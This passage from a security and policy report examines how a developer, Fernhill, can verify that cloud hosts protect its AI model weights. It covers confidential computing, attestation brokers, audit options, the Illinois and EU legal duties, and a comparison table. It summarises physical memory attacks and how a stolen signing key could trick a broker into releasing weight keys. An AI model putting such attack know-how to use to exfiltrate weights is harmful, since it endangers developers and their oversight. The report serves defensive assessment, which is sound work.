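The provider's administrators then run a machine whose contents they can't read through the host software. Fernhill's fourth entry, on staff access to hosts, matters much less, and so does the part of the third that concerns other customers on the same host. The approved measurements and the broker's settings are now Fernhill's own controls, which its SOC 2 auditor can test. This improves on the carve-out, where the auditor would have had to assume that the provider's administrators behaved properly.

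According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the provider must still guarantee that nobody has leaked the secret key in the hardware that signs the reports, and that the hardware measures the software correctly. Their design covers only a model in use, so an unencrypted backup would defeat it. It also leaves out the security of connections between accelerators. Fernhill has to review its own software carefully, because attestation will confirm a program that leaks the weights if Fernhill approved it.

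The three hyperscalers all offer some form of confidential computing, so Fernhill may only need to choose the right type of machine. The broker is harder. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, a draft standard from the confidential computing company OPAQUE for releasing keys only to approved machines. OPAQUE reports running the exchange on an Nvidia H100 accelerator and on AMD and Intel servers at Azure and Google Cloud. The public test suite has 91 cases, but it uses made-up evidence and skips the checks on accelerators. Passing all 91 shows that a developer's code follows the rules, but the developer still has to test the machines it plans to use.

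The protection can have little effect on speed. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same work with the protection on and off on one server with eight Nvidia B200 accelerators. Well-configured systems lost about 1 to 3% of their speed when answering questions, and poorly configured ones lost 30 to 40%. Fernhill would need less than one extra machine to make up for a 3% loss across its cluster of twenty, but about nine to thirteen more to make up for a loss of 30 to 40%. Training on eight accelerators ran 10 to 13% slower, because the chips exchange far more data and encrypt all of it. Engineers also lose some tools for finding performance problems, because those tools could reveal protected data.

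Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which would benefit from a low figure, but they tested both settings on the same hardware and describe their method in detail. They did not test whether the protection works.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks confidential computing for model weights and other key components fourth in importance. Anthropic says it is researching and building confidential inference, partly to protect its weights, but this doesn't show how many of its hosts use the technology today.

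### Attackers who can touch the machine

In 2025, researchers published three attacks on the memory protection that confidential computing relies on. Two of them, Wiretap and Battering RAM, work on servers with an older type of memory. The third, TEE.fail, works on current servers. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the Xeon 6 line, which Asad and Grunseid used in their speed tests, among the affected processors.

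All three attacks need physical access to the server. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of attacks like TEE.fail at under $1,000, so the price would not deter anyone who already has that access. The TEE.fail team recovered secret keys from memory that the processor was supposed to protect. They told SecurityWeek that their attack also breaks attestation for Nvidia's accelerators, because that attestation depends on a protected virtual machine on the main processor.

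Nobody can carry out these attacks over the internet, and The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory. The keys the team recovered are also tiny compared with a terabyte of model weights.

But an attacker may need to steal only a small signing key. Fernhill's broker trusts a machine because of the signature on its report, so if an attacker has the signing key, the broker may accept a report about a machine that offers no protection and hand over the key to the weights. Pogorelec notes the same limit in the Weight Custody Manifest, since a valid signature doesn't show whether the signing key has been stolen. Revoking the stolen key helps only after someone discovers the theft.

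The chipmakers don't plan to close this gap for existing products. AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it would provide no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for its technology. Intel also kept its position that they are out of scope. A repair would require changes to the processors' encryption hardware, and in *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers waiting for them unrealistic.

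Sources disagree about whether the weights are encrypted in the accelerator's own memory. Asad and Grunseid describe them as encrypted throughout, including in that memory, but they assumed this protection, so their description is weak evidence on this point. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe accelerators that decrypt the weights and hold them unencrypted in private memory. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for hiding how weights are laid out in that memory, warns that someone with physical access could still recover them with confidential computing on. Fernhill should ask the manufacturer whether the exact chip it rents keeps the weights encrypted in memory.

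This is a problem for anyone aiming for RAND's two highest security levels, SL4 and SL5. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's summary of RAND's report, both levels call for trusted execution environments with protection against physical attacks. Intel and AMD treat the attacks that TEE.fail demonstrated as out of scope, so their current products alone don't meet that condition.

Since the processor can't fully protect itself, its location matters. Ordinary attestation shows which code is running but not where, so a broker can't tell a server in a guarded data center from an identical one in an attacker's workshop. Rezabek and colleagues propose adding a second signature from a security chip whose certificate comes from the cloud provider, which would link the workload to one of that provider's machines. Sakurai proposes a simpler method, in which the organization that runs a machine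 signs a certificate for the processor's unique number. In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about five milliseconds.

Either method would stop the attacker with a workshop, but not a technician inside the right data center. Rezabek and colleagues assume that a cloud provider won't attack its own machines because the damage to its reputation would outweigh the gain, which is close to Karnofsky's position in the argument over Anthropic's hosts. Sakurai leaves out attackers who can reach the organization's machines and makes the organization responsible for its own physical security. More generally, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a 2026 survey, treats the surroundings of such a machine as something to evaluate separately from its attestation.

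Confidential computing removes much of Fernhill's dependence on the provider's administrators. Fernhill therefore still depends mainly on the control in its first entry, which governs who can open a running server. The carve-out report excluded that control, and the provider's report covers it mainly through tests of badges and entry records.

Still, Fernhill can now ask for less than an inclusive examination of everything the provider does. It could request evidence on whether, in one room, two people attend every repair, cameras cover the racks, and someone checks each server for added parts before it returns to service. A provider that would refuse a full audit might agree to an assessor's visit on those three points.

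### How far legal audit duties reach

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring audits of AI developers. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. The Act requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. A developer qualifies if it trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with its affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Fernhill would probably be too small to qualify.

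The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to publish a safety framework that describes how it secures unreleased model weights against unauthorized modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". That phrase is broad enough to include a cloud host's staff. The act also requires the auditor to report whether the developer has substantially complied, and to assess the developer's internal controls, including how its contractors implement them. A regulator could argue that a cloud host is such a contractor.

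The auditor's powers are too narrow to support that argument. The act entitles the auditor to materials reasonably necessary for the audit but has no provision on entering a data center. It places the audit duties on the developer, which can hand over its copy of the host's SOC 2 report and its own monitoring records but can't order the host to do anything. An auditor could criticize a developer that had no evidence about its host. But if a developer had stated in its framework that it relies on the host's SOC 2 reports, and did rely on them, the auditor might find that it had complied.

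The duty to report incidents has a similar gap. The act treats theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a host's employee copied a model without causing such harm, the developer would not have to report it unless the theft fell under another part of the definition.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy of the report. It may redact details from the copy to protect trade secrets or security, and information about a cloud provider could easily be redacted for either reason.

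These points come from the text that the Illinois Senate passed. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists no House amendments before both chambers passed the bill, so the signed law should match the Senate text.

California also requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights. But neither California's law nor New York's requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under California's law, a developer can therefore publish claims about its host without an auditor checking them first.

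The European Union's AI Act is clearer about data centers. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, its term for the most capable ones, to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. This applies even when the developer rents that infrastructure. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to show compliance, and Brundage and colleagues rate it as fully covering information security. The code also calls for outside evaluators, but mainly to test what models can do. As in Illinois, the duty rests with the developer, while the host still decides whom to let into the data center.

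### The options against Fernhill's eight entries

The table applies each option to Fernhill's list. Its entries are inferred from how the options work, on the assumption that the provider agrees wherever its agreement is needed.

| Entry | Inclusive examination of selected hosts | Right to inspect | Inherited controls under FedRAMP | AAL-3 or AAL-4 review | Own keys and confidential computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
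| 1. Physical entry | Tested | Seen on the day of the visit | Assessed in authorized regions | Inspected at AAL-4 | Still needed, and more important |
| 2. Destruction of media | Tested | Records and a sample | Assessed in authorized regions | Host's records | Mostly unnecessary if disks hold only encrypted copies |
| 3. Isolation between customers | Tested, if the scope names accelerators and network cards | Testable from two accounts | General requirement, perhaps without accelerators | Hardware tests at AAL-4 | Less important, depending on the chip |
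| 4. Provider staff's access to hosts | Tested | Access records | Assessed in authorized regions | Host's records | Less important for administrators, but not for technicians |
| 5. Encryption keys | Tested, if the scope includes the key service | Access records | Divided in writing | Fernhill's part in detail | Mostly Fernhill's own control |
| 6. Changes to host software and firmware | Tested, if the scope names firmware | Change records | General requirement | Hardware tests at AAL-4 | Fernhill can refuse some outdated or altered versions |
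| 7. Monitoring | Tested | Alert records, if the contract allows | Assessed in authorized regions | Host's records | Still needed |
| 8. Notice of incidents | Procedure tested | Deadline possible in the same contract | Deadlines for federal agencies | Fernhill's part in detail | Still needed |

Customers and regulators usually can't use these options themselves, because they have no contract with the host. They can ask the developer what it has done:

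1. Which companies' machines and buildings hold copies of the weights, including training sites, backups and copies licensed to a cloud provider's own service?
2. Which of those copies fall inside the SOC 2 system boundary, and does the report include or exclude each host's controls?
3. For each control assumed at a host, which test in which report supports it, and when did that report's period end?
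4. Has anyone independent tested how the host clears accelerators between customers and updates their firmware?
5. Does the contract let the developer or its assessor inspect the host, and when did someone last do so?
6. Can anyone at the host obtain the key to the weights without the developer's approval?
7. Does confidential computing protect every copy in use, and can the developer verify that the machine is in the host's data center?
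8. Who may open a running server that holds the weights, and how would the host notice an added device?
9. How many hours does the host have to report an incident, and whom must the developer tell next?
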